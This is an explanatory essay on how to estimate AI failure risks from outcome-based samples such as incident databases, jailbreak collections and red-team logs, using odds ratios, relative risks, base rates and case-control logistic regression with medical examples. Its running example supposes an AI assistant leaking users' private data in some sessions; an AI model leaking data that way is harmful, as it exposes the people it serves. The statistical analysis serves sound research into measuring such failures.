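# What Samples of AI Failures Can Reveal About Risk: Odds Ratios, Relative Risks and Missing Base Rates

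## Risks, odds and three ways of sampling them

An outcome-based sample is a set of records chosen according to whether an event had happened. Medical researchers have relied on such samples since about 1950, because watching healthy people until some of them fall ill is slow and expensive. In *Fundamental Measures of Disease Occurrence and Association*, a textbook chapter on cancer statistics, Breslow and Day (1980) estimate that stable incidence rates for most cancers require a population of at least a million. It is much quicker to find people who already have the disease and compare them with people who don't.

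Much of the public evidence about AI failures includes few ordinary sessions in which nothing went wrong. Incident databases record harmful events, and jailbreak collections record prompts that got a model to do something its developer had trained it to refuse.

Suppose a developer keeps a file of sessions in which its AI assistant leaked private data, and web access was on in 56% of them. The developer wants to know whether web access makes leaks more likely, and by how much. The file alone can't answer this, because the developer also needs to know how often web access is on across all sessions. If that figure is also 56%, the file shows what we would expect if web access had no effect on leaks. If it is 20%, web access looks much riskier, and how much riskier depends on which measure the developer picks.

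### The measures

Take an invented deployment of 1,000,000 sessions, and pretend that someone has checked every one of them for the failure.

| | Failed | Did not fail | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web access on | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |
| Web access off | 800 | 799,200 | 800,000 |
| All sessions | 1,800 | 998,200 | 1,000,000 |

Web access is the risk factor here, meaning a feature of a use or deployment that may change the chance of failure. The factor frequency is the share of all uses in which the factor is present, 20%. The million sessions are the exposure, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define as the opportunity for harm to occur. For a self-driving car the natural unit would be miles. (Epidemiologists often use "exposure" for the presence of a risk factor instead, which causes endless confusion.)

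The risk of failure is the share of sessions that fail: 0.5% with web access and 0.1% without. The base rate is the same share taken over all uses, 1,800 in a million or 0.18%. Epidemiologists would say prevalence or incidence. Strictly, prevalence counts everyone who has a disease at a given moment and incidence counts new cases, so a failed session is closer to the second, though AI researchers tend to write "prevalence" anyway. The base rate is an average of the two risks, weighted by how common the factor is:

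base rate = (0.2 × 0.5%) + (0.8 × 0.1%) = 0.18%

Two measures compare the risks directly. The relative risk is the risk with the factor divided by the risk without it, 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The risk difference is the risk with the factor minus the risk without it, 0.4 percentage points, or four extra failures for every thousand sessions with web access on. A large relative risk can accompany a very small risk difference. If the risks were 0.005% and 0.001%, the relative risk would still be 5, but there would be only four extra failures in 100,000 sessions, and the developer might reasonably fix other problems first.

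A loose definition of failure can also lower the relative risk without changing the risk difference. Suppose the developer also counts a second kind of failure, which occurs in another 0.1% of sessions whether or not web access is on. The risks become 0.6% and 0.2%, so the relative risk falls from 5 to 3, while the risk difference stays at 0.4 points. Breslow and Day report the same point from the early debates about smoking, where the relative risk was the better guide to which particular disease an agent caused. The point applies to AI data too, because "failure" there often covers very different problems.

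Odds are a different way of writing a risk. If the risk is p, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of failures per non-failure. A risk of 0.5% means 1 failure to 199 non-failures, and a risk of 0.1% means 1 to 999. The odds ratio is the odds with the factor divided by the odds without it:

odds ratio = (1/199) / (1/999) = 999/199 ≈ 5.02

This is almost the relative risk, because failures are so rare that dividing by the number of non-failures gives nearly the same result as dividing by the total. The two measures differ more when failures are common. Risks of 50% and 10% also give a relative risk of 5, but the odds are 1 and 1/9, so the odds ratio is 9. Few people find odds ratios intuitive, but they are useful because, with a proper comparison group, they can still be estimated when cases are sampled by outcome.

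The last measure is the attributable fraction, the share of all failures that would disappear if the developer removed the factor, assuming its effect is causal. It equals the base rate minus the risk without the factor, all divided by the base rate. It depends on both the factor's frequency and the relative risk, since a dangerous feature that hardly anyone uses can't account for many failures.

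Some authors call this fraction the "attributable risk", but others use that term for the risk difference. Jun and Lee (2021), in *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions*, mean the difference. Breslow and Day mean a share of cases, and *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* also uses the term for the fraction. Breslow and Day trace the share to a 1953 paper by Levin, while *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* also traces the idea to Levin in 1953 but defines it as one rate minus another. The two quantities are on different scales. A risk difference of 0.4 percentage points can go with a fraction near zero or near 100%, depending on how many sessions have the feature and how often sessions without it fail.

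The developer asked about causes, but of these measures only the attributable fraction is defined in terms of them. Users may switch on web access mostly for hard jobs, which fail more often anyway. *STA 2101F Notes on 2 × 2 tables, and case-control studies* (2022) gives a medical example of this problem. Researchers surveyed 1,314 women in 1972–1974 and followed them for twenty years, by which time 139 of the 582 smokers and 230 of the 732 non-smokers had died. That is a relative risk of about 0.76, which makes smoking look protective. Once age is adjusted for, smoking is associated with a higher risk of death. Jun and Lee therefore define a causal relative risk: among otherwise similar people, the chance of the event if all of them had the factor, divided by the chance if none did. If the plain relative risk for web access is 5, the causal one might be higher or lower.

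### Three ways to draw the sample

Nobody has the full table for a real deployment. Analysts look at only some of the sessions, and the way they choose those sessions fixes certain numbers in advance, so the sample can't reveal them.

The simplest scheme is to sample sessions at random, ignoring both web access and outcome. The analyst fixes only the sample size, so all the measures above can be estimated. But failures are rare. Ten thousand random sessions from the invented deployment would include about 18 failures, far too few to estimate any of those measures precisely.

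In the second scheme, the analyst samples by risk factor, drawing 5,000 sessions with web access on and 5,000 with it off, and checks which ones failed. Medical researchers call this a cohort or prospective study. The analyst chose to have web access on in half the sample, so the factor frequency is lost. The base rate is lost too, because the sample's failure rate of about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%, mixes the two risks in the wrong proportions. The analyst can still estimate each risk separately and use the two to calculate the relative risk, the odds ratio and the risk difference.

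The third scheme is to sample by outcome, for example by keeping all 1,800 failures and drawing 1,800 sessions at random from those that didn't fail. These are the counts to expect under each scheme:

| Scheme | On, failed | On, did not fail | Off, failed | Off, did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (10,000) | 10 | 1,990 | 8 | 7,992 |
| By risk factor (5,000 + 5,000) | 25 | 4,975 | 5 | 4,995 |
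| By outcome (1,800 + 1,800) | 1,000 | 359 | 800 | 1,441 |

The method in the last row is attractive because it gives by far the most failures in the smallest sample. But the sample was designed to be half failures. Someone who forgot this and divided failures by sessions would conclude that 74% of sessions with web access fail, against 36% of those without. The true figures are 0.5% and 0.1%. Their estimate of the ratio between the two rates would also be wrong, about 2 instead of 5.

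This sample shows how often web access was on among the failures (56%) and among the rest (20%). By Bayes' theorem, those two shares are enough to calculate the odds ratio. King and Zeng (2002) note in *Estimating Risk and Rate Levels, Ratios, and Differences in Case-Control Studies* that case-control designs like this one give the relative risk only if the event is assumed to be rare, and give risks and risk differences only if the base rate is known.

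Doll and Hill's 1950 study of smoking worked this way. According to *STA 2101F Notes on 2 × 2 tables, and case-control studies*, they took 709 lung-cancer patients from twenty London hospitals and paired each with a patient without cancer who was at the same hospital and of the same sex and five-year age group. Among the cancer patients, 688 smoked, compared with 650 of the others. Half the people in the study had lung cancer only because Doll and Hill chose one comparison patient for each cancer patient.

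A case is a record in which the failure happened, and the comparison group is the set of records that the analyst compares the cases with. In an outcome-based sample, that group is a random sample either of non-failures (a case-control sample) or of all uses, failures included (a case-population sample). The choice hardly matters for the invented deployment, since 1,800 sessions drawn from all use would contain about three failures. In practice, a case-population sample can be a lot easier to get, because nobody has to check whether the comparison records failed. In one of the examples that Jun and Lee analyse, the cases are members of Rio de Janeiro's drug gangs who answered a survey, and the comparison group comes from Brazil's 2000 census, which didn't ask about gang membership.

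### Three kinds of AI data

Incident databases collect harmful events, mostly from public sources. The AI Incident Database archives events in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm. Its editors follow Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), under which they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, and file later news stories about an event under the existing record. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and uses language models to pick out incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. *The Agent Incident Registry*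 (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers only AI agents, systems that act through tools and delegated authority. Of its 487 records, 285 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, nearly all without any actual victim. These collections have no comparison group of uneventful sessions, and a failure that happens has only some chance, called the reporting probability, of entering the dataset.

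Red-team records come from people who are trying to make a system fail. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes testers who learn what a model is not supposed to do and then prompt it repeatedly, with different strategies, to make it do that. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successful. Each successful attack is a failure of the system, and so counts as a case. Sometimes the rate is calculated per goal instead of per attempt, so several tries at the same harmful request may count as one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate as an estimate of a probability over some distribution of attack goals, under stated conditions about what the attacker knows and can do. The testers choose that distribution.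 A published collection of the jailbreaks that worked is an outcome-based sample, but a full record of a red-team exercise is not, because it includes the unsuccessful attempts.

Production logs are the records that a system generates while people use it. As Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a log can include the user's messages, the model's responses and reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and details such as timestamps and error codes. Unlike incident databases, logs include uneventful sessions, but the failures aren't marked, so a person or another program has to look for them. An analyst can sample from logs in any of the three ways. Dubois and colleagues suggest random draws for some purposes and deliberate oversampling for others, such as studying conversations about a mental health crisis that make up only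 5% of the total. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled ordinary ChatGPT conversations uniformly to estimate how often models misbehave. For comparison they used an outcome-based sample, also from production logs, made up of prompts that OpenAI had kept because earlier models had misbehaved on them.

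## Why an odds ratio survives sampling on the outcome

Three studies published in 1950, including Doll and Hill's, linked cigarettes to lung cancer by comparing the smoking habits of patients with those of other people. According to Breslow's *Case-Control Studies*, critics objected that such comparisons gave no information about the disease rates people wanted to know. In 1951 Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, showed that they do give one thing about rates, the odds ratio.

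### Cornfield's identity

The developer in the invented deployment wants the chance that a session fails given that web access is on. The sample of 1,800 failures and 1,800 non-failures gives the reverse, the chance that web access is on given that the session failed. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B:

P(failed | on) = P(on | failed) × P(failed) / P(on)

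P(not failed | on) = P(on | not failed) × P(not failed) / P(on)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds of failure with web access on, and P(on) cancels:

odds with web access on = [P(on | failed) / P(on | not failed)] × [P(failed) / P(not failed)]

The same steps for sessions with web access off give:

odds with web access off = [P(off | failed) / P(off | not failed)] × [P(failed) / P(not failed)]

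The last bracket in both lines is the base rate written as odds, and the sample can't reveal it. But it is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we divide one by the other:

odds ratio = [P(on | failed) / P(off | failed)] / [P(on | not failed) / P(off | not failed)]

The left side is the odds ratio of failure given the factor. The right side is the odds ratio of the factor given failure, which can be estimated from a case-control sample alone. The identity is exact whether failures are common or rare, so rarity matters only when interpreting the result as a relative risk.

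With the sample's counts, the odds ratio is (1,000/800) / (359/1,441) ≈ 5.02, the same as in the full table of a million sessions.

The developer kept every failure and about 1 in 555 of the non-failures, so sampling left the failure column of the table unchanged and shrank the non-failure column by a factor of about 555. The odds ratio is (on, failed) × (off, not failed) divided by (off, failed) × (on, not failed). The top and bottom each contain one number from the non-failure column, so this factor cancels. Calculating a risk means adding the two columns before dividing, so the factor doesn't cancel, which is why the ratio of the in-sample failure rates was about 2 instead of 5. That ratio also depends on how many non-failures the developer draws. With 18,000 of them, it would be about 4.1, while the odds ratio would still be 5.02.

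In a later paper, *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, Cornfield writes out the full formula for the relative risk, including the base rate. He then drops the base rate because it is tiny for most diseases, and calls what remains the relative risk. Breslow and Day do much the same in *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, another chapter of their textbook. As a result, a "relative risk" in an older case-control paper is often an odds ratio.

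The University of Toronto's *Notes on 2× 2 tables, and case-control studies* (2022) give an odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.0) for Doll and Hill's patients.

### Many factors at once

A single odds ratio is rarely enough. Because web access may go with harder jobs, the developer will want to compare sessions of similar difficulty, and probably of similar length and with similar tools. The usual method is logistic regression, which models the odds of failure as

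log odds of failure = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a risk factor, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, or as a number if it is a quantity. The intercept α is the log odds when every x is zero. Each slope β is the log of the odds ratio for a one-unit increase in that factor, with the others unchanged. All logarithms here are natural. With web access as the only factor, α = log(1/999) = −6.91 and β = log(5.02) = 1.61.

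This model treats the factors as given and the outcome as random. A case-control sample is the other way round, since the developer decided in advance to have 1,800 failures and 1,800 non-failures, and what varies is the factors those sessions turn out to have. Strictly, then, the likelihood (the probability of the data, as a function of the unknown quantities) should be a product of one term for each record. For a failure with factors x, the term is

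P(x | failed) = P(failed | x) × P(x) / P(failed)

and for a non-failure it is the same with "not failed" in place of "failed". The logistic model supplies only P(failed | x). The formula also contains the base rate and P(x), the frequency of every combination of factors across all use. With ten present-or-absent factors there are 1,024 combinations, and the developer knows the frequency of none of them.

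Part of the answer comes from asking how the sampling changes the odds. Let s₁ be the sampling fraction for failures, the share of them that the developer keeps, and let s₀ be the same for non-failures. Among sessions with factors x, the sample contains s₁ × P(failed | x) failures for every s₀ × P(not failed | x) non-failures. So the odds in the sample are s₁/s₀ times the odds in the deployment, whatever x is. Taking logs,

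log odds in the sample = α* + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where α* = α + log(s₁/s₀)

The slopes are unchanged and the intercept shifts by a constant. Here s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 1,800/998,200, so the shift is log(s₁/s₀) = log(554.6) = 6.32 and α* = −6.91 + 6.32 = −0.59. With web access off, the sample has 800 failures and 1,441 non-failures, which gives the same intercept, log(800/1,441) = −0.59.

Breslow and Day give this derivation in *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, but point out that it is fully justified only if each session was selected independently of the others. Most studies fix the totals instead, which makes the selections slightly dependent, so the correct likelihood is the more awkward one that includes P(x).

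Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that an analyst can fit the ordinary logistic model to case-control data as if the data had not been sampled on the outcome, and still get the right odds ratios and large-sample standard errors for the slopes. Cornfield had shown that the odds ratio for one factor is the same whether it is calculated from the odds of the outcome given the factor or the odds of the factor given the outcome. Prentice and Pyke's result covers any number of factors, including continuous ones such as session length.

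An ordinary logistic fit also maximises the likelihood for records sampled on the outcome. In the pool of 3,600 records, the joint distribution of outcomes and factors is the logistic model with intercept α*, multiplied by the distribution of factors in the pool. If we assume nothing about the distribution of factors, its best estimate is the frequencies in the data, and it has no influence on the slopes. The remaining constraint is that the model must reproduce the share of failures the developer chose, one half. An ordinary logistic fit with a free intercept always does this, because at the best-fitting values the predicted probabilities add up to the number of failures in the data. In the example, the predicted probability of failure is 73.6% for the 1,359 sessions with web access on and 35.7% for the 2,241 with it off, which gives a total of 1,800 failures.

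Anderson found in 1972 that an ordinary logistic fit gives the maximum-likelihood slopes for case-control data. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, call this a "remarkable discovery", but note that Anderson's proof covered only discrete factors, and that Prentice and Pyke removed the restriction. Robins and two co-authors proved in 1994 that in large samples no method can get more precise slopes from the same records unless it assumes more than the logistic model does. Breslow and colleagues filled in the details in their 2000 paper.

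Even knowing the base rate wouldn't make the slope estimates more precise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective score tests versus prospective score tests for genetic association*, contrast this with testing whether a group of genetic variants with small effects is associated with a disease at all, where knowing the base rate does help.

The sample cannot recover α. It gives −0.59, but the records don't show how much of that comes from the deployment and how much from the sampling. Suppose the same 1,800 failures had come from ten million sessions instead of one million, with web access still on in a fifth of them. The developer would draw practically the same 3,600 records, even though the assistant would fail a tenth as often.

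The same gap affects many causal measures, according to *A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis* (2026). For example, *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* (2026) needs a known base rate to estimate how likely it is that a case would not have happened without the factor.

*Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data* (2024) shows that one kind of outside information, the average of a factor over the whole population, can be enough to recover α. In the example, web access is on in 55.56% of failures, 19.94% of non-failures and 20% of all sessions, and only a base rate of 0.18% is consistent with all three figures. This doesn't work in practice when failures are rare, because a sample of 1,800 non-failures typically misses the true share by about a percentage point. If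 the sample gave 20.9% instead of 19.94%, the estimated base rate would be negative.

### How much precision is left

The standard error of a log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. For the sample of 3,600 it is

√(1/1,000 + 1/800 + 1/359 + 1/1,441) ≈ 0.076

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.61 on the log scale, which corresponds to odds ratios from about 4.3 to 5.8. A logistic regression with web access as the only factor gives the same interval, as the University of Toronto notes show algebraically.

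If the developer used all million sessions, the standard error would be 0.0475 and the interval would run from about 4.6 to 5.5. The sample contains only 0.36% of those sessions, but its interval is only about 1.6 times as wide on the log scale, because small counts contribute most to the standard error and both analyses use the same 1,800 failures. Drawing four non-failures for each failure would narrow the interval to between 4.5 and 5.6, and drawing more would narrow it little further. A random sample of 3,600 sessions would include only six or seven failures, and the same formula (which is unreliable with so few) would give an interval from about 1 to 24.

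One small cell in the table is enough to make an odds ratio very imprecise. Cornfield gives the example of a study of physicians, in which 3 of 63 lung-cancer patients and 11 of 43 others didn't smoke. The odds ratio for smoking is 6.9, but his interval, inverted to compare smokers with non-smokers, runs from about 1.6 to 34. An AI developer with sixty recorded failures could easily have an equally imprecise estimate.

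Sampling can also waste information the developer already has. Suppose the logs record web access for every session and someone has already marked all the failures, but judging how hard each task was requires reading the transcript. The developer might read only the 3,600 sampled transcripts and fit the model to those sessions. Cain and Breslow (1988) say of similar medical studies that this approach gives unbiased estimates but can be very inefficient, because it ignores the full dataset's information on the outcome and the main factor.

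### What has to be true of the sample

The first requirement is that the failures and the non-failures are each a random sample of their own group. Breslow and Day assume that the cases are all the new cases in the study period, or a random sample of them, and that the comparison group represents everyone at risk who stayed free of the disease. If the developer took the non-failures from one convenient customer, who has web access on in 40% of sessions without a failure, the odds ratio would be about 1.9 instead of 5.02. The error would come entirely from the comparison group, whose share of web access differs from the share among all non-failures.

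A comparison group should come from the underlying population, which Breslow defines as everyone who would have entered the study as a case if they had developed the disease. With cases from one hospital, that means the people whom that hospital would have diagnosed. For a file of data leaks, it means the sessions that would have ended up in the file if they had leaked. If only customers with a security team report leaks, the sessions without leaks should come from those customers too.

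The second requirement is that selection depends on the outcome and not on the risk factors. Suppose the developer's file includes every failure with web access on but only half of those with it off, perhaps because leaks to the web are easier to notice. The sample would have 1,000 and 400 failures instead of 1,000 and 800, and the odds ratio would double to 10.0. The 95% interval would run from about 8.5 to 11.8, and a larger sample would only tighten it around the wrong number. In general,

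odds ratio in the sample = true odds ratio × (k₁/k₀) / (m₁/m₀)

where k₁ and k₀ are the chances of keeping a failure with and without the factor, and m₁ and m₀ are the same chances for non-failures. The formula also shows that the requirement is slightly stricter than it needs to be. If the developer also kept non-failures with web access on at twice the rate of the others, the two distortions would cancel. Incident databases, where some failures are likelier to become public than others, have no such matching distortion to rely on.

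Third, the model needs a freely estimated intercept to absorb the effect of the sampling. Suppose the developer knows that the true α is −6.91 and fixes the intercept at that value when fitting the sample. The slope then includes the shift of 6.32 as well as the true effect, and the odds ratio comes out at nearly 2,800. Leaving out the intercept gives an odds ratio of 2.8.

If the sampling fractions differ between groups, each group needs its own intercept. Say that 250,000 of the million sessions come from businesses, with web access on in half of them, and 750,000 come from consumers, with web access on in a tenth. The risks are 0.5% with web access and 0.1% without it in both groups, which gives the same totals as before. The developer keeps all the failures and draws 900 non-failures from each group, so business sessions are heavily overrepresented among the non-failures:

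| | On, failed | Off, failed | On, not failed | Off, not failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 625 | 125 | 449 | 451 | 5.02 |
| Consumer | 375 | 675 | 90 | 810 | 5.02 |
| Pooled, one intercept | 1,000 | 800 | 539 | 1,261 | 2.93 |

The intercept shift is log(249,250/900) = 5.62 for businesses and log(748,950/900) = 6.72 for consumers, so a single intercept can't fit both groups. With a separate intercept for each group, the model recovers 5.02. Lee, Scott and Wild, in *Efficient estimation in multi-phase case-control studies*, use additional intercepts to handle designs in which researchers sample in several stages. But with separate intercepts, we can no longer tell from the sample whether business sessions are riskier than consumer ones, because the intercepts mix that difference with the sampling fractions. Similarly, Doll and Hill matched on age, so their study can't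 show how lung-cancer risk changes with age.

This fix needs groups of a reasonable size, as Prentice and Pyke note. Doll and Hill's matched pairs are the extreme example, with only two people in each group. In large samples, an ordinary logistic fit with a separate intercept for every pair gives the square of the true odds ratio, so 5 would come out as 25. The standard remedy in statistical software is conditional logistic regression. It models the probability that the case is the one with the factor, given that each pair contains one case, and this makes the intercepts cancel out.

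### When the logistic form is wrong

The fourth requirement is that the risks follow the logistic form. This always holds for a single factor that is either present or absent, because the model has two free parameters to describe two risks. It can fail when a factor varies in amount, or when several factors interact in ways the model leaves out.

Suppose sessions use zero, one or two external tools, in equal numbers, and the risks of failure are 0.01%, 0.01% and 0.1%. The first tool adds no risk, and the second multiplies the risk by ten. A model with a single slope wrongly assumes that each extra tool multiplies the odds by the same amount. It estimates an odds ratio per tool of about 4.5 when fitted to every session, but about 4.0 when fitted to equal numbers of failures and non-failures. Prentice and Pyke's guarantee does not apply when the model is wrong, so the slope can depend on how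 the developer drew the sample.

Economists had also faced this problem. Someone studying how people travel to work can interview bus passengers at bus stops and drivers in car parks, which is cheap because people who made the same choice gather in the same place. Manski and Lerman (1977) developed an estimator for such samples in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* and suggested that the approach would also suit decisions about schooling, jobs, medical care and where to live. Their method weights each record by the share of its outcome in the population divided by the share of that outcome in the sample. In the invented deployment, each failure gets a weight of 0.0018/0.5 = 0.0036 and each non-failure gets 0.9982/0.5 ≈ 2.0.

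The weights restore the proportions of the full deployment, so a weighted fit recovers α as well as the slopes. Weighting also works for more than two outcomes and for models that aren't logistic, where sampling on the outcome doesn't simply shift the intercept. In the tools example, weighting would bring the estimate back to 4.5.

Researchers disagree about whether that makes weighting the better choice. *The Logit Model and Response Based Samples* (1989) argues that researchers should not ignore the sampling unless they really believe the logistic form is right, because if it is wrong, a weighted fit can still be interpreted as the best prediction a logistic model can give for the population. *Case-control estimation is more complicated than you think* (2015) notes that the weighted fit usually loses some precision when the model is right. Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of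 weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, compared weighted and unweighted fits under wrong models and concluded that the conventional view of weighting as more robust "is not always justified".

Neither 4.5 nor 4.0 is much use to the developer, because neither shows that the first tool is harmless. A model with separate coefficients for one tool and two tools would be better. Either method would then give odds ratios of about 1 and 10 relative to no tools, and the sampling would again make no difference. I expect most of the practical gain to come from checks like this, not from the choice of weights.

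Calculating the weight of 0.0036 also requires the base rate of 0.18%, which a case-control sample doesn't contain. *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models* points out that early work on choice-based samples dealt only with cases where the researcher already knew the population shares. A transport planner can often find those shares in a census, but a developer with a file of leaks usually has no similar source.

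## What the base rate adds to an odds ratio

An odds ratio of 5.02 could come from an assistant that leaks data in one session in a million or from one that leaks in most sessions. To convert it to a relative risk or a risk difference, the developer needs one more number, and the simplest to use is the risk of failure when the factor is absent.

### From an odds ratio to a relative risk

Call the risk of failure p₀ with the factor absent and p₁ with it present. By definition, the odds ratio (OR) times the odds without the factor gives the odds with it:

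p₁/(1 − p₁) = OR × p₀/(1 − p₀)

Solving for p₁ gives

p₁ = OR × p₀ / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

and dividing by p₀ gives the relative risk (RR):

RR = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

Zhang and Yu (1998), in *What's the Relative Risk?*, recommended this formula to medical researchers, who often read odds ratios as if they were relative risks. For an odds ratio of 5 it gives:

| Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Relative risk | Risk difference (percentage points) |
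|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.98 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 4.81 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 35.7% | 3.57 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 1.67 | 33.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 1.09 | 7.8 |

The relative risk falls with each row of the table, because a risk can't go above 100%. The risk difference rises at first, peaks at 38.2 points when p₀ is about 31%, and then falls. A comparison of jailbreak techniques against a weakly defended model could easily fall in the bottom two rows, where an odds ratio of 5 greatly overstates how much the technique multiplies the risk.

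Zhang and Yu's example compares two hospitals' raw death rates for newborns of very low birthweight, which were 18% at Hospital A and 24% at Hospital B. After adjustment for how ill the babies were initially, the odds ratio for A relative to B was 3.27, which a reader could mistake for about three times the risk. With Hospital B's rate of 24% as p₀, the formula gives a relative risk of 2.12. Zhang and Yu suggest correcting the odds ratio when the outcome occurs in more than 10% of the study population and the odds ratio is above 2.5 or below 0.5.

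The 3.27 in the example compares similarly ill babies, but the 24% is Hospital B's raw death rate for all its babies. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* (2022) warns that combining such figures usually exaggerates the relative risk when outcomes are common and the risk without the factor varies a lot, and that the converted confidence interval can look too precise.

Suppose half of an assistant's sessions are easy jobs, which fail 5% of the time without web access, and half are hard jobs, which fail 60% of the time. If the odds ratio for web access is 5 in both groups, web access raises the risk to 20.8% for easy jobs and 88.2% for hard ones. Across all sessions, the risk rises from 32.5% to 54.5%, a relative risk of 1.68. Putting 5 and 32.5% into the formula overestimates the relative risk as 2.17. The developer can avoid this error by converting the risks separately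 for easy and hard jobs, then averaging them.

How much this matters depends on the data. In one of Zhang and Yu's simulations, a true relative risk of 3.0 produced an adjusted odds ratio of 27.4, which the formula corrected to 2.9. In another, a true relative risk of 2.0 came out as 2.3.

### Rare failures

The relative risk and the odds ratio differ by a simple factor:

RR/OR = (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

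If both risks are tiny, the odds ratio divided by the relative risk is almost exactly 1. *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2022) shows that when both risks are below δ, this ratio lies between 1 − δ and 1/(1 − δ). Treating the odds ratio as a relative risk is therefore wrong by at most about 1% when both risks are below 1%. Epidemiologists call the assumption that both risks are small the rare-disease assumption, and it is why Cornfield could drop the base rate from his formula.

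A low base rate doesn't guarantee this condition, though, because it applies to both risks. Jun and Lee give an example with a base rate of 1% and a factor present in 70% of cases and 10% of non-cases. The odds ratio is (0.7/0.3)/(0.1/0.9) = 21. The risks are 6.6% with the factor and 0.34% without it, so the relative risk is about 19.7.

That gap is small, but it grows if the factor is rarer among the non-failures. Suppose a jailbreak template appears in 70% of harmful responses and only 0.1% of other responses, and the base rate is again 1%. The odds ratio is 2,331 and the relative risk is about 290. They differ this much because 88% of responses with the template are harmful, even though harmful responses are rare overall.

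Even where the approximation is good, the odds ratio gives the developer only the relative risk. When p₀ is small, the risk difference is roughly p₀ × (OR − 1), so it shrinks in proportion to p₀. King and Zeng point out that the rare-disease assumption, taken literally, makes the risk difference zero however strong the effect is.

*Causal inference via propensity scores for case-control studies* (2026) describes the same limit for newer causal methods. If failures are rare enough, the non-failures are practically the whole population, so an analyst can use them to estimate how common the factor is among different kinds of users. But they can estimate the risk of failure when the factor is present only up to an unknown constant, which depends on the base rate and the share of failures in the sample.

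Another sampling design doesn't require failures to be rare, at least when measuring failures per unit of time. Whenever an agent fails, the analyst picks a few other agents that are still running without a failure. King and Zeng explain that these samples give the ratio of the failure rates with and without the factor, provided the factor multiplies the rate by the same amount throughout. Sets of about six agents, including the one that failed, can be nearly as precise as using every running agent. To get the rates themselves, the analyst still needs outside information, such as how many agents were running at the time of each failure.

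### With a known base rate

If the developer learns the base rate b, Bayes' rule turns the case-control sample back into risks:

risk with web access on = P(on | failed) × b / [P(on | failed) × b + P(on | not failed) × (1 − b)]

In the invented deployment, the risk of failure with web access on is (0.5556 × 0.0018) / (0.5556 × 0.0018 + 0.1994 × 0.9982) = 0.5%. The same calculation for sessions with web access off gives 0.1%. The developer can use these two risks to calculate the relative risk of 5 and the risk difference of 0.4 percentage points, without assuming that failures are rare.

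With many factors, it is easier to correct the logistic regression. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, call the method prior correction. The slopes are already right, so the analyst only has to subtract from the intercept

log[((1 − b)/b) × (s/(1 − s))]

where s is the share of failures in the sample. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.0018 this is the shift of 6.32 calculated earlier. After subtracting it, the developer can calculate a risk for any combination of factors.

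The other method is to weight the records, as Manski and Lerman proposed. King and Zeng note that the usual standard errors for a weighted fit are badly wrong. Once the standard errors are corrected, they would choose weighting in most cases where the base rate is available, because social scientists often use the wrong model.

King and Zeng's data on war had 303,814 records, one for each pair of countries in each year, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. They argue that researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful records with little effect on the conclusions. Researchers could also get the base rate easily, because wars are well documented and anyone can count pairs of countries. An AI developer can count sessions just as easily, but probably has no complete list of the ones that leaked data.

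Medical researchers often have to estimate that missing total. In *The causal effect and impact of reproductive factors on breast cancer* (2021), researchers in Iran's Fars province had complete records for 787 of the 1,020 patients registered at one centre. They estimated that the centre received 85% of the province's new cases, which implied a total of 1,200, so they gave each patient a weight of 1,200/787, or about 1.52. They gave each of the 928 women in the comparison group a weight of about 1,451, because the group was drawn from a population of 1,346,630. These weights let them estimate risk differences as well as relative risks.

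The risk differences depend heavily on the 85% figure. If the centre had received only 60% of new cases, the province would have had 1,700 new cases, and every estimated risk and risk difference would be about 42% higher. The relative risks would hardly change. An AI developer who estimates total leaks from reported ones faces the same problem, and usually knows less about what share gets reported.

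A developer could instead check a random sample of sessions to estimate the base rate, and use the case-control sample for everything else. If a check of 10,000 sessions finds 18 leaks, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 0.11% to 0.28%. Ignoring sampling error in the case-control data, the risk difference for web access could then be from 0.24 to 0.63 percentage points, while the relative risk stays at about 5. Collecting more failures wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes entirely from uncertainty in the base rate. *A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis* criticizes most weighting methods for treating the base rate as exact, which would hide this uncertainty.

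### With only a range

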